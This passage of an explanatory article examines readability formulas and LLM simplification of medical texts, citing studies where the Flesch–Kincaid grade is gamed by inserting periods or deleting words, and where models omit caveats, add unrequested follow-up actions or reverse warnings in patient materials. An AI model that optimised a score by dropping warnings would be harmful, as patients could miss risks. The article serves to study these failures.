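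Their paper ends by listing the conditions for using a formula at all. One is that the text is "honestly written", meaning that its author was trying to communicate something and not to satisfy the formula. Any leaflet revised to reach a grade level fails this condition.

Padding a text can lower its grade, as splitting sentences does. Adding "We are glad to help" to the original warfarin text lowers its grade from 4.9 to 3.7, because the new sentence is short and contains only one-syllable words. The warning is as hard to read as before, and the patient has more text to read. Layout can raise the grade. The Government of Canada's *Readability formulas, programs and tools* explains that formulas count from period to period, so a bulleted list, which helps readers, registers as one very long sentence. Leaflets commonly list contraindications this way. Turning the list back into short sentences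 would improve the score but make the text harder to scan.

### Gaming the score on purpose

In *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) measured how far crude edits can move the grade. They took the output of five computer systems that simplify news articles and applied six edits, such as inserting a period at a random place or replacing the longest word in a sentence with "the". They applied each edit to between 10% and 100% of the sentences and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

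For a system called Dress-Ls, the results with every sentence edited were as follows:

| Edit to each sentence | Grade |
|---|---|
| None | 5.02 |
| Insert "the" at random | 5.19 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 |
| Insert a period at random | 1.42 |
| Insert a period and replace the longest word | 0.16 |

Inserting "the" made little difference because a short word lengthens the sentence but lowers the average number of syllables per word. Deleting "may" makes little difference for the same reason. Inserting periods at random lowered the grade most. With periods added to only 10% of the sentences, the grade of Dress-Ls fell to 4.54, which put it ahead of a rival system, Hybrid, which had scored 4.78.

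The formula does not measure meaning, as these edits to the warfarin text show. Adding a period after "Do not" improves the grade from 4.9 to 4.0, but the text now reads "Do not. Take it if you have kidney disease or use an anticoagulant such as warfarin." Replacing "anticoagulant", the longest word, with "the" improves the grade to 2.8 and leaves a sentence that makes no sense. In medical writing the longest word is often the name of the drug or disease, so replacing it tends to remove the part of a caveat that identifies who is at risk.

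Tanprasert and Kauchak also checked whether two other common measures would detect the edits. BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with a simplification written by a person, fell from 0.237 to 0.171 under the harshest edit to Dress-Ls. SARI, a measure designed for simplification that compares what a system adds, keeps and deletes, never changed by more than 0.004. A developer who relied on the grade and SARI would have seen a large improvement in the grade with no apparent loss of quality.

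Tanprasert and Kauchak worry less about anyone publishing leaflets with periods scattered at random than about systems that drift towards a better score unintentionally, because they happen to split or shorten sentences. Their data contain a likely case. Of the three systems they discuss in most detail, Hybrid had the best unedited grade. It cut the average sentence from 23 words to 12 without splitting any, and they conclude that it did so by deleting material. The sentences came from news stories, so the study does not show how many caveats a simplified medical text would lose, but it does show that an ordinary system can get a good grade by leaving things out.

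They recommend that researchers stop using the grade to rank systems and report its components separately, together with figures such as the proportion of sentences that a system splits. This would help with the warfarin text if the report also included the word count. Deleting the warning gives a grade of 1.5 and rewording it in the plainest terms gives 1.1, but the first version has 12 words and the second has 31. The practice they criticized has continued. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) uses the Flesch–Kincaid grade, alongside BLEU, SARI and one other measure, to compare simplifications by language models.

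### Checking a text and writing to the formula

The formulas' defenders accept much of this criticism. One defender was the psychologist George Klare, who studied readability for decades. His 1975 review, quoted in Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*, found the evidence for simple word and sentence counts "quite conclusive" as long as "predictions are all that is needed". In a 1981 reply to critics, listed on John Benjamins' *George R. Klare*, he considered formulas valid for prediction but not for producing clear writing.

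Readability formulas predict difficulty better than critics sometimes allow. *The Principles of Readability* (DuBay, 2004) describes a 1969 project in which John Bormuth tested 164 features of texts on 2,600 pupils. Bormuth built 24 formulas, some with as many as 20 variables, and found that variables other than word and sentence difficulty improved the predictions little. Walter Kintsch, a psychologist who had criticized the formulas for ignoring how readers connect ideas, later conceded that vocabulary and sentence length were the strongest predictors of difficulty. A high score on an ordinary draft is therefore a good reason to look at it again.

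For revising a text, Klare recommended what Duffy and U'Ren call "readable writing". The writer looks for more familiar and concrete words, which are usually shorter, and does not shorten words just to improve the score. Duffy and U'Ren distinguish between wanting a good short word and simply wanting a short word. For example, "blood thinner" is arguably a good short term, but "bad kidneys" is only short.

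AHRQ's *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, guidance from a US federal health agency, turns this into a procedure. If a text scores too high for its audience, the writer circles long words, and short words that might be difficult, and asks whether readers are likely to know them. The writer also circles and checks long sentences and short ones with complicated grammar, then simplifies or clarifies whatever needs it. In the warfarin text, this would flag "anticoagulant" and the 16-word sentence, but nothing in the procedure suggests removing the warning. AHRQ also tells writers to take out headings, bulleted points and stray punctuation before using software to calculate a score, so contraindications in a bulleted list do not affect the score.

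Klare's distinction is hard to maintain once a writer has to reach a particular score. Duffy and U'Ren observe that reorganizing a text or adding examples may help readers but hardly affects the grade, so a writer whose draft fails has to change its words and sentences. Software makes it easy to revise and rescore a draft until it passes. Klare's *Readable Computer Documentation* (2000) acknowledges that computerized tests sometimes encourage people to misapply the formulas.

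Official advice is divided. *Toolkit Part 7*, from the *Toolkit for Making Written Material Clear and Effective* by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, warned that imposing a grade-level requirement "has the potential to do harm". The government rescinded the toolkit as guidance in March 2024. Massachusetts, in *Lowering the grade level of your writing*, describes lowering the grade as a way of writing that "improves clarity". In 1986, Anderson and Davison noted that publishers ignored the formula designers' warnings against using the formulas to revise text. They thought this understandable, since the warnings are not part of the formula and are easy to overlook beside an impressive correlation.

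DuBay replies that critics have produced little evidence of widespread misuse, and that careful editors easily spot a text written to improve its score. Editors may well notice chopped-up sentences, which sound stilted, but they are less likely to notice deletions. "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Drink plenty of water" reads smoothly, and an editor who has not seen the original has no reason to suspect that a warning was removed from between the two sentences.

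## Whether a lower score means better understanding

Dropping a few caveats might be worthwhile if a lower reading grade helped patients understand the rest of the leaflet. But a score can predict how well readers understand a text even if lowering the score would not help them. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to lower a text's grade and test whether readers understand the new version better than the original.

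### Five experiments with Navy recruits

Duffy and U'Ren took eight passages from a standard reading test and wrote three simpler versions of each. In the first, they replaced uncommon words with familiar ones from word lists, which changed 26% of the content words. In the second, they kept the vocabulary but broke up the sentences. The third combined both changes.

| Version | Words per sentence | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
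|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| Simpler words | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 |

These averages match the scores of the individual passages, although the summary of the same report gives 11.3, 9.6 and 7.7 for the first three versions.

Duffy and U'Ren tried to give simplification its best chance of working. They followed Klare's advice to look for familiar words instead of merely short ones. Klare had also argued that readers can cope with a difficult text if they are motivated, know the subject or have plenty of time, so the researchers chose recruits who had little motivation and did not know the topics. Four of the experiments gave the recruits different reading tasks:

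| Recruits | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | Preview the questions, read the passage, then answer | 60.0% correct with the original words, 63.3% with simpler words |
| 571 | Answer under time pressure with the passage in view | Among the weakest readers, 26.0% correct with the original words, 30.7% with simpler words |
| 124 | Fill in every fifth word of the passage | A difference of 1.5 percentage points between the original and the version with both changes |
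| 244 | Read the passage, hand it over, then see the questions | Among weaker readers, a 13% improvement with simpler words |

Duffy and U'Ren considered only the last of these gains large enough to matter in practice. In the timed experiment, making both changes lowered the text's grade level from about three grades above the weakest readers' reading level to about two grades below it, with no practical benefit.

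Shorter sentences lowered the grade far more than simpler words did, but they never produced a significant improvement. Recruits in the timed experiment scored lowest on the version with shorter sentences, although that difference could have been due to chance. When weaker readers had to remember what they had read, they did best on the version with simpler words, at grade 10.1, and less well on the version with both changes, even though its grade was lower, at 5.5.

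Some of the benefit of simpler words may have come from the test itself. Duffy and U'Ren matched the vocabulary of the questions to that of the passages, so recruits who read simpler passages also answered simpler questions.

For the fifth experiment, Duffy and U'Ren reanalysed the data from two of the others and found that the grade predicted which of the eight passages the recruits would find hard. Among the original passages, the correlation between grade and number of correct answers was −0.70 in one experiment and −0.57 in the other, where −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. Among the passages with both changes, it was even stronger, at −0.77 and −0.84. It almost disappeared for the version with simpler words only, and eight passages are few. Overall, the grade was still a fairly good guide to which passages were harder, but cutting it by six levels hardly helped anyone. The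 likely reason is that the passages with high grades dealt with harder subjects, which the rewriting did not change.

Earlier experiments had produced similar results. Klare's 1963 survey found six studies in which researchers had varied the difficulty of words or sentences, and only one, on vocabulary, had a positive result. Siegel and colleagues later lowered the reading level of technical materials by 3.5 grades and saw a marginal improvement in one of three experiments. Tuinman and Brady left the text unchanged and taught readers its difficult words. The readers' knowledge of those words improved by 20%, but they understood the text no better.

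Simplification could help patients reading leaflets more than it helped recruits taking reading tests. The recruits were young men reading general prose, and about 90% had a high school diploma. Duffy and U'Ren accept that simplification can help when a text is extremely difficult, meaning that much of the vocabulary is unfamiliar to readers, the sentences are very complex and the task involves more than looking something up. Radiology reports and journal articles probably meet these conditions for most patients. Patients also often have to remember a warning after they have put the leaflet away, which resembles the one task in which simpler words clearly helped.

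### Medical texts tested on readers

The best evidence that simplification helps comes from a Google study, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The study randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini model, or both. The 31 texts covered six subject areas, and the study excluded anyone with an educational background in the area they would read about. Two five-option multiple-choice questions followed each text.

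Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals. The improvement was much larger for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 20.6). The three questions with the largest gains (38, 28 and 28 points) all concerned biomedical texts. Readers who could not look back at the text while answering scored lower, but simplification helped them about as much. These results are strong evidence that a language model can make medical research easier for lay readers to understand.

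The trial is not evidence for lowering the grade level, however. Guidroz and colleagues chose not to rely on the Flesch–Kincaid score when developing their system, partly because changes in it corresponded poorly to people's ratings of how easy a text was. They had one model rate readability from 1 to 10, while another split the original into separate claims and checked what happened to each in the rewrite. A missing claim or lost nuance was penalized twice as heavily as a lost detail, and an invented fact four times as heavily. The system revised its own instructions over 824 rounds to improve readability while reducing these errors. The trial tested a form of simplification that penalized omissions, so its results may not apply to a chatbot simply asked for sixth-grade English.

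A second study, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), compared summaries written by GPT-4 with summaries that people had already written for lay readers. It used 50 biomedical abstracts that came with human-written summaries. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, following instructions that stressed simplicity, informativeness, coherence, faithfulness, all four or none of them. The 150 participants, recruited online, had no medical training. After reading a summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the summarized study's purpose, methods and findings.

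All six kinds of GPT-4 summary had significantly lower reading grade levels than the human-written ones. Participants rated the GPT-4 and human-written summaries about equally simple and coherent, although the summaries GPT-4 wrote with instructions to be simple were rated lowest for simplicity. Participants answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. When they wrote down what they remembered in a separate task, the differences were not significant.

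Only 459 of the 1,346 complete online responses met the researchers' stricter standards for attention and time spent, but the researchers report that the overall patterns were the same in this smaller group. They could not tell which features of the human-written summaries helped readers. Length may have been one, since these summaries were the shortest. A readability formula based on averages does not measure the total length of a text.

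The results of Guo and colleagues do not contradict those of Guidroz and colleagues, because the two teams used different baselines. A model can improve on an expert text not meant for the public and still do worse than a person who wrote for lay readers. The study by Guo and colleagues is still a counterexample to the idea that readers better understand the text with the lower grade level.

Newer models may do better. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 lay readers read three expert-written summaries of Cochrane reviews. For three other reviews, the same readers first asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary tailored to those questions. Comprehension was higher with the personalized summaries. But readers always saw the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped them with the personalized ones, and asking questions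 may have taught them as much as the summary did. Chan and colleagues also found that personalization could increase the risk of invented content and of reinforcing readers' biases.

Simplifying patients' test results has so far shown only a small measured benefit for understanding. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, randomly assigned 803 people to read either a radiologist's report on a brain scan or a version simplified by a language model. The average quiz score was 5.61 out of 7 for the original and 5.78 for the simplified report, a statistically significant difference of about one extra correct answer for every six readers. More than 80% of participants had a university degree, and readers of the original already answered most questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. A sample with more people who struggle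 with medical text might have shown a larger benefit.

### Perceived understanding

Many studies ask readers whether they understood a text instead of testing them. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized experiments that took this approach with digital therapeutics, which are software programs that treat a health condition. The researchers recruited 500 people with insomnia symptoms and 500 smokers. Half of each group read the manufacturer's explanation of a relevant program, and the other half read a version simplified by GPT-4o. Participants rated their own understanding from 0 to 4 before and after reading.

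| Topic and version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia, simplified | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Insomnia, original | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Nicotine dependence, simplified | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Nicotine dependence, original | 1.32 | 1.35 |

The simplified texts clearly made people feel better informed, while the originals made almost no difference. But Seo and colleagues asked no factual questions, so nobody knows whether readers learned more. The simplified versions also had clearer paragraphs and highlighted key points, while the originals were in plain text, so some of the improvement may have come from formatting.

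Researchers and news outlets often describe patients' ratings of their own understanding as comprehension. *The Impact of Large Language Model-Generated Radiology Report Summaries on Patient Comprehension* (Berigan, Short and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial of 99 patients, all of whom could see their standard radiology report. Some also received a summary by Google's Gemini model, a patient-friendly version called a Scanslated report, or both. According to AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*, the researchers used surveys to gauge patients' understanding. Patients who received the Scanslated report had about three times the odds of reporting a higher level of understanding, and those who received both had about five times the odds. AuntMinnie describes no such gain for the Gemini summary alone.

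Staff edited 41 of the 51 Gemini summaries in that trial before patients saw them, usually to remove suggestions about prognosis, treatment or causes. A clinic that released unedited summaries would be giving patients something the trial did not test.

A study of lung cancer screening reports shows how easily the distinction between self-reported and measured comprehension gets lost. Sohn Lab's *AI-Generated Summaries Improve Patient Understanding of Radiology Reports* says that model-written summaries "improved comprehension" and reduced anxiety, with the greatest benefits among people who reported lower English and health literacy. However, the study's title, as listed in RSNA News' *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, begins with "Self-reported comprehension". The result would be important if it also holds for measured comprehension, because plain language is supposed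 to help these readers most. But people with low literacy may simply feel more relieved to see familiar words.

Ratings from small panels have the same limitation. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, 13 assessors, 11 of them laypeople, found the model's summaries more readable than those by human researchers. About half were satisfied with the detail in the model's summaries, and most of the rest found them too superficial. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a systematic review of 38 studies, also used ratings and readability scores as its main outcomes.

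Readers' ratings partly reflect comprehension. In the study by Guo and colleagues, people who rated a summary higher also tended to answer more questions correctly, and ratings of faithfulness predicted this best. In the study by Guidroz and colleagues, simplification improved accuracy, confidence and perceived ease. But readers in Guo and colleagues' study learned more from human-written summaries, and their ratings did not show this. Participants who called themselves experts on a topic also gave the fewest correct answers. A patient who wrongly feels informed can be worse off than one who feels confused, because the confused patient has a reason to ask the pharmacist.

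### How well readability measures match human judgment

The grade may be a poor guide to how easy readers find a text, as well as to what they learn from it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with human ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, which researchers in the field used most, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, so it accounts for about 3% of their variation (0.16 squared). The best formula, Dale–Chall, reached 0.37, or about 14%. All five language models that rated the same summaries did better than any formula, and the best reached 0.56, or about 31%.

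With only 60 summaries, these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the Flesch–Kincaid correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, so its disadvantage against Dale–Chall could be partly due to chance. An example from the study suggests why the formulas do badly. Raters gave a summary about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The summary used the long medical name but explained that it meant "a very serious lung disease". The explanation helps readers, but the formulas still count the syllables in the name. A caveat that names and explains a disease may similarly be easy to understand despite its high grade.

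More elaborate measurements have not solved the problem. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, calculated 1,066 features of simplified English texts, such as how common the words were and how closely adjacent sentences were related, as well as eight traditional formulas. They compared these measures with human ratings of 600 simplified sentences and 500 simplified paragraphs. No measure correlated above 0.22 with the simplicity of the sentences, or above 0.30 with that of the paragraphs. None of the eight formulas was among the ten strongest predictors of simplicity in either set. Some measures correlated more strongly, up to 0.43, with whether a rewrite had preserved the meaning, but that is still too weak to establish that a particular leaflet has done so.

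Eye tracking avoids the need for ratings. For *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults as they read news articles, either in the original or as simplified by language teachers. Native English speakers spent 12 milliseconds less per word on the simplified texts, and other readers spent 32 milliseconds less. The researchers then asked whether readability scores could predict where simplification would make reading easier.

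In one study, 20 scoring methods, including traditional formulas, commercial systems and recent language models, all predicted reading ease poorly. Simple properties of the words predicted it better, especially surprisal, which measures how unexpected each word is given the words before it. Language models may therefore reproduce people's opinions of a text better than formulas do, but still be poor at predicting how easily people read it.

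Formulas do better when the texts differ widely in difficulty. *PlainMedScale* (Brocai, Papagno and Ohta, 2026) compares German medical articles on the same topics from four sources: a manual for professionals, its edition for patients, a government health website and a plain-language section of a pharmacy magazine. Their average scores on a traditional German formula were 12.2, 10.8, 10.3 and 6.8, in the expected order, and every step was statistically significant. The density of medical jargon also fell at each step, but several other measures, such as the share of nouns, did not change consistently. So a formula can identify a professional text that is unsuitable for patients. But the patient manual and the government website differed by only half a grade, which is too little to be a basis for choosing between two individual articles.

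Brocai and colleagues note that, of the four sources, the government website and the pharmacy magazine indicate when a symptom needs medical attention or when a procedure is routine, while the patient edition of the manual offers little practical guidance. Here the sources with lower scores also gave patients better guidance on when to get help, which is a counterexample to the idea that easier texts must contain fewer important caveats. That guidance was the result of the writers' decisions about what patients needed to know, and the low scores were calculated from the finished text.

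### What a comprehension test can miss

Testing readers is better than asking for their opinion, but a test measures understanding only of the points its questions cover. Almost anyone who read the earlier warfarin text with its warning removed could say how many tablets to take and whether to take them with food. The text would get full marks on a test with only those two questions, even though a patient on warfarin who relied on it could take a dangerous combination of drugs.

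Removing a caveat can even raise the comprehension score. With less to read and remember, readers may answer questions about the rest more easily, just as the women who saw the shorter breast cancer chart were better at reporting survival rates. A developer who chooses the version with the highest comprehension score may therefore choose the one without the caveat. Comprehension is a much better target than the grade, but a score on a few questions, like the grade, is only a proxy for it.

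The trials of model-written text differ in how likely they were to detect a missing caveat. Guidroz and colleagues wrote their questions without seeing the simplified versions, so a question could be about something the model had left out. But they asked only two questions about each text. If a text makes ten claims and each question covers a different one, chosen at random, a particular caveat has a one in five chance of being tested. Guo and colleagues asked about the purpose, methods and main results of each study, so their questions would reveal a missing side effect only if it was a main result.

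Chan and colleagues made sure that readers could answer every question from the summary alone. This is fair to readers, but means the test cannot detect information missing from the summary. Medical annotators then selected questions about each review's motivation and results, and left out details of the methods as less important for lay readers. But weaknesses in the methods are often the reason to doubt a systematic review's result.

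Researchers can design tests that detect missing caveats. The American and Norwegian trials of summaries about glasses and COVID-19 did this by asking readers how uncertain the benefit was, and American readers did worse when the summary left the uncertainty out. A question about whether glasses seemed to prevent infection might have shown no difference. A similar test of the warfarin leaflet would describe a woman who takes warfarin and ask whether she should start the tablets, because someone who had read only the shortened version would have to guess.

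## What language models leave out when they simplify medical text

The warfarin leaflet is a made-up example, and real rewrites may lose more or less than it suggests. To measure the loss, researchers compare a model's rewrite with its source and record what is missing or wrong. Lee and colleagues did this with radiology reports rewritten at many grade levels, so their study directly tests whether aiming for a lower grade removes information patients need.

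### Radiology reports at 17 grade levels

Lee and colleagues took 500 CT and MRI reports from one hospital and had the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each report 17 times, once for every reading level from grade 1 to grade 17. The one-line prompt asked the model to "transform" the report to the chosen level. The researchers avoided the word "simplify" because they thought it might encourage the model to drop details.

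Ten radiologists then rated rewrites of 100 reports, ten of their own each. They scored each rewrite out of five for meaning, five for word choice and five for grammar, and a total of at least 13 counted as accurate. At grade 13, about the level of the originals, 97% of the rewrites were accurate. At grade 10 the figure was 89%, the first statistically significant fall, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the model could simplify reports to grade 11 but not reliably lower. But when they compared the radiologists' full scores instead of the share of accurate rewrites, the fall was already significant at grade 12.

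At grade 7, 32 of the 100 rewrites scored below 13, and 20 could have changed the patient's management. Of these 20, eight replaced a specific term with one that was too general, seven omitted something crucial and seven changed the meaning; some had more than one fault. Counted strictly, crucial omissions affected 7% of the reports, but an overly general term can also remove a caveat. In one rewrite, a compressed spinal cord became pressed "nerves" in the neck, which many people would consider less serious.

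The liver report that Lee and colleagues describe in most detail shows how a caveat can disappear from a text that still looks complete. The radiologist had found a new, irregular lesion 2.7 cm across and recommended an MRI or ultrasound scan to find out whether it was a metastasis, meaning cancer that had spread from elsewhere. The grade 7 version read "There's a new bump in part 3 of your liver" and added that the doctor needed more pictures to see what it was. It kept the recommendation but left out the possibility of metastasis, which was the reason for the scan. Lee and colleagues warn that a patient who saw only this version might consider the scan optional. If so, that possibility passes the removal test, although nobody checked how patients would react.

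The grade target did not require this omission. The two sentences in the rewrite score about 1.9 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, far below the grade 7 that the prompt requested. Adding "It could be cancer that has spread, or it could be something else" raises the score only to 2.3. The model may have left out the caveat because a request for seventh-grade English leads it to imitate texts for children, which seldom mention cancer. If so, the omission comes from what the model associates with a grade level, not from the formula.

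### Weaknesses of the design

A clinic could get better results than this experiment did, because the prompt did not tell the model to keep diagnoses, warnings or follow-up advice, and the researchers tested only one model. The raters judged rewrites of their own reports, so they knew what they had meant but may have been attached to their own wording. Only five of the 100 reports described a normal scan, so the figures do not apply to patients with normal scans.

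Lee and colleagues also counted possible changes in management only at grade 7, not at grade 13, so it is unclear how many of the 20 cases were due to the lower grade. But the number at grade 13 would probably have been small, because all 20 cases had accuracy scores below 13 and only 3% of the grade 13 rewrites scored that low.

The study's other measure, PubMed-BERTScore, is weaker evidence. It uses a language model trained on medical abstracts to calculate how similar a rewrite is to the original. The share of rewrites above the chosen threshold fell from 95% at grade 13 to 68% at grade 10, a much steeper drop than in the radiologists' ratings. But similarity also fell as the requested level rose from grade 13 to grade 17, where the radiologists found no loss of accuracy. Any change of wording lowers the score, including the changes needed to put a text into plain language.

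### Lower error rates in a review of 38 studies

In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, Alabed and colleagues found far fewer errors. They combined 38 studies, which covered 12,922 rewritten reports and did not include the study by Lee and colleagues. Clinicians gave the ratings in the table. The errors include missing information as well as false statements.

| Measure | Result | Number of studies |
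|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.53 out of 5 | 14 |
| Reports with any error | 7.2% | 13 |
| Reports with a clinically significant error | 0.9% | 2 |
| Suitability for release to patients | 3.93 out of 5 | 3 |
| No potential for harm | 3.79 out of 5 | 6 |

The hospital in Lee and colleagues' study carried out 5,687 CT and MRI scans in just over seven weeks. If it had sent patients a rewritten report for every scan, an error rate of 0.9% would have meant about 50 reports with errors, and a rate of 20% would have meant more than 1,100.

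The reading grade does not explain the difference. In the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined, the rewritten CT reports averaged grade 7.3, close to the level at which Lee and colleagues found 20 problems in 100 reports. Both results can be correct because the researchers measured different things.

An average rating can hide a minority of bad reports. If 80 of 100 reports earned a full 5 for completeness and the other 20 averaged 2.65, the mean would still be 4.53. The clinicians' lower ratings for release and harm suggest that they had reservations about some reports they considered largely complete.

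The definition of a serious error also varies. Alabed and colleagues describe clinically significant errors as those that could alter the diagnosis or its severity, whereas Lee and colleagues also counted effects on follow-up. The error in the liver report might or might not count as serious, since the rewrite stated no wrong diagnosis and kept the recommended scan. The 0.9% figure comes from only two studies, which found 38 such errors in 4,037 reports. Alabed and colleagues found very large differences between studies in general and advise caution about the combined figures.

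*Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline*, a June 2026 study, tested a system built specifically to simplify cancer reports. Radiologists checked its explanations of 100 CT reports on colorectal cancer. None missed a finding about the cancer or one that called for action, but 39% left out a minor incidental finding, such as a kidney cyst or a change due to an earlier operation. The omission rate was either 0% or 39%, depending on whether the definition of an omission includes minor findings. The removal test would not flag most of these omissions, but 6% of the explanations left out an incidental lung lesion, and some lung lesions need another scan.

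Alabed and colleagues also found that the rewritten reports were often longer than the originals. The models replaced technical terms with simpler words and added definitions, explanations and analogies. This may be why the ratings for completeness were high, since a model with no length limit has less reason to leave things out. But a longer rewrite can still lose important details. In Lee and colleagues' study, a spine report grew from 81 words to 141 when the model rewrote it at grade 7. The rewrite kept all eight numbered findings but described one of them, a rare condition called crowned dens syndrome, only as unexpected bone growth and hardening. Without the name, the patient could no longer look up the diagnosis or mention it to another doctor.

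### Discharge summaries

Discharge summaries record what happened to a patient in hospital, mainly for the patient's other doctors. They are much longer than radiology reports, and researchers who turn them into patient texts usually shorten them drastically. Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, had GPT-4 rewrite 50 summaries. Doctors on the team had spent six weeks refining the prompt through hundreds of versions, aiming for one page at a sixth-grade reading level.

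The rewrites did well on the usual measures. The average reading grade fell from 11.0 to 6.2, and the average length from 1,520 words to 338. Scores on a checklist of features that make a text understandable, such as clear organization and layout, rose from 13% to 81%. But when 25 junior doctors compared the rewrites with the originals, only 54 of their 100 reviews gave the top rating for accuracy. In the other 46, the doctors named omission as the main fault 24 times and reported invented information only four times. They saw a possible safety risk in 18 reviews.

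The doctors also checked whether each rewrite covered eight required elements, and in 56 of the 100 reviews they rated all eight complete. In 43 reviews they noted that the patient had undergone a procedure, and in 17 of those they rated its description incomplete.

These figures overstate the model's own omissions. Zaretsky and colleagues suspected that much of the original text was duplicated, so a 78% cut in length does not mean that 78% of the information was lost. They had also decided in advance to exclude some kinds of information, including diagnostic studies. One reviewer reported a safety risk because a rewrite did not mention two nonspecific imaging findings, but that omission may have resulted from the researchers' decision rather than from the model. Two doctors reviewing the same rewrite agreed only 48% of the time on whether it deserved the top rating for accuracy, though they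 agreed 88% of the time on completeness.

Zaretsky and colleagues worried more about invented information than about omissions, because patients can still find omitted information in the original summary. But the original summaries average 1,520 words at an eleventh-grade reading level, and the patients who most need a simplified version are the least likely to read them.

Omitting follow-up advice is a more serious problem, since patients may have to act on that advice alone. Stanceski, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *The quality and safety of using generative AI*, used the older GPT-3.5 to write patient instructions from 100 discharge summaries. The instructions covered medicines and follow-up actions, such as appointments, tests and wound care. Doctors and pharmacists found that 90 of the 100 sets of instructions included every medicine, but only 50 included every follow-up action, and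 42 added at least one action that was not in the discharge summary.

The clinicians traced potentially harmful safety problems to the model in 18 of the 100 sets of instructions. In one, the model doubled a dose of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, from one 400 mg tablet twice a day to two tablets twice a day. Half of the sets left out at least one follow-up action, and missing an appointment or blood test can change what happens to a patient. Judgments about follow-up actions were less reliable than those about medicines, however, because discharge summaries do not always make clear what counts as an action.

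### Leaflets and drug warnings

Researchers who simplify leaflets have paid less attention to omissions. Of the 31 studies that Krenn and colleagues reviewed, 20 checked the content of the rewritten texts, and only one rated omissions directly. A few others estimated how much content remained. In one, GPT-3.5 kept 80% of the content on average. In another, which used only seven leaflets, 95% of GPT-4's rewrites kept at least three quarters of the information, compared with 68% of Gemini's.

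Such percentages do not show which information was lost. If a leaflet makes 20 statements and four of them are warnings, a rewrite can drop every warning and still keep 80% of the content. Information could easily have been lost, because GPT-3.5 shortened the text in all eight analyses that counted words, and GPT-4 did so in 15 of 19.

Documents that consist almost entirely of warnings can lose the most when simplified. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to rewrite two such types at a sixth-grade level: drug safety communications, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues to announce new risks, and medication guides, which explain a drug's risks to the patients who take it. The safety communications averaged grade 13 before rewriting and, after a single prompt, 10.1 with ChatGPT and 8 with Gemini. The medication guides fell from grade 22 to 7.1 and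 6.5, respectively. A grade of 22 is higher than any level of schooling and may partly reflect bulleted lists, which inflate the score.

Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan concluded that the rewrites were technically accurate and retained the key messages. A medication guide needs more than that, because a rewrite could convey that a drug may damage the liver and still omit the warning that patients with hepatitis should not take it.

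Studies that report high accuracy may not have looked for omissions. In *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models*, Will, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to each "translate" 60 articles from the websites of American heart, cancer and stroke organizations to a fifth-grade level. Two staff members without clinical roles looked for places where the rewrite changed or misrepresented the original message, and a doctor checked the texts they flagged. The reviewers found four inaccurate rewrites out of 180.

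One of these errors reversed a caveat. The original article explained that papillomas, growths in the milk ducts of the breast, can be painful. Claude's version said that they "won't hurt you". If Claude had left out the sentence about pain instead, the remaining text could have been accurate by the study's definition. The low error rate therefore doesn't show how much Claude omitted.

### Grade targets, length limits and summarizing

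Three features of a prompt could cause a model to leave something out. A grade target discourages long words and long sentences. A length limit forces cuts even when the text is already easy to read. A request for a summary requires the model to select the main points, and a warning that applies to a few patients is seldom one of them. A clinic needs to know which feature causes the omissions because the remedies differ. It can keep its sixth-grade target and ask for a full rewrite if the cause is summarizing, but if the cause is the grade target, it has to accept a higher grade level or find a way to restore what the model drops.

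The study by Zaretsky and colleagues cannot distinguish between these causes because its prompt combined all three. The researchers attributed much of the omission to their efforts to make the text readable and understandable, which included limiting the number of words in a sentence or document. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test a version without the limits.

#### Summarizing without simplifying

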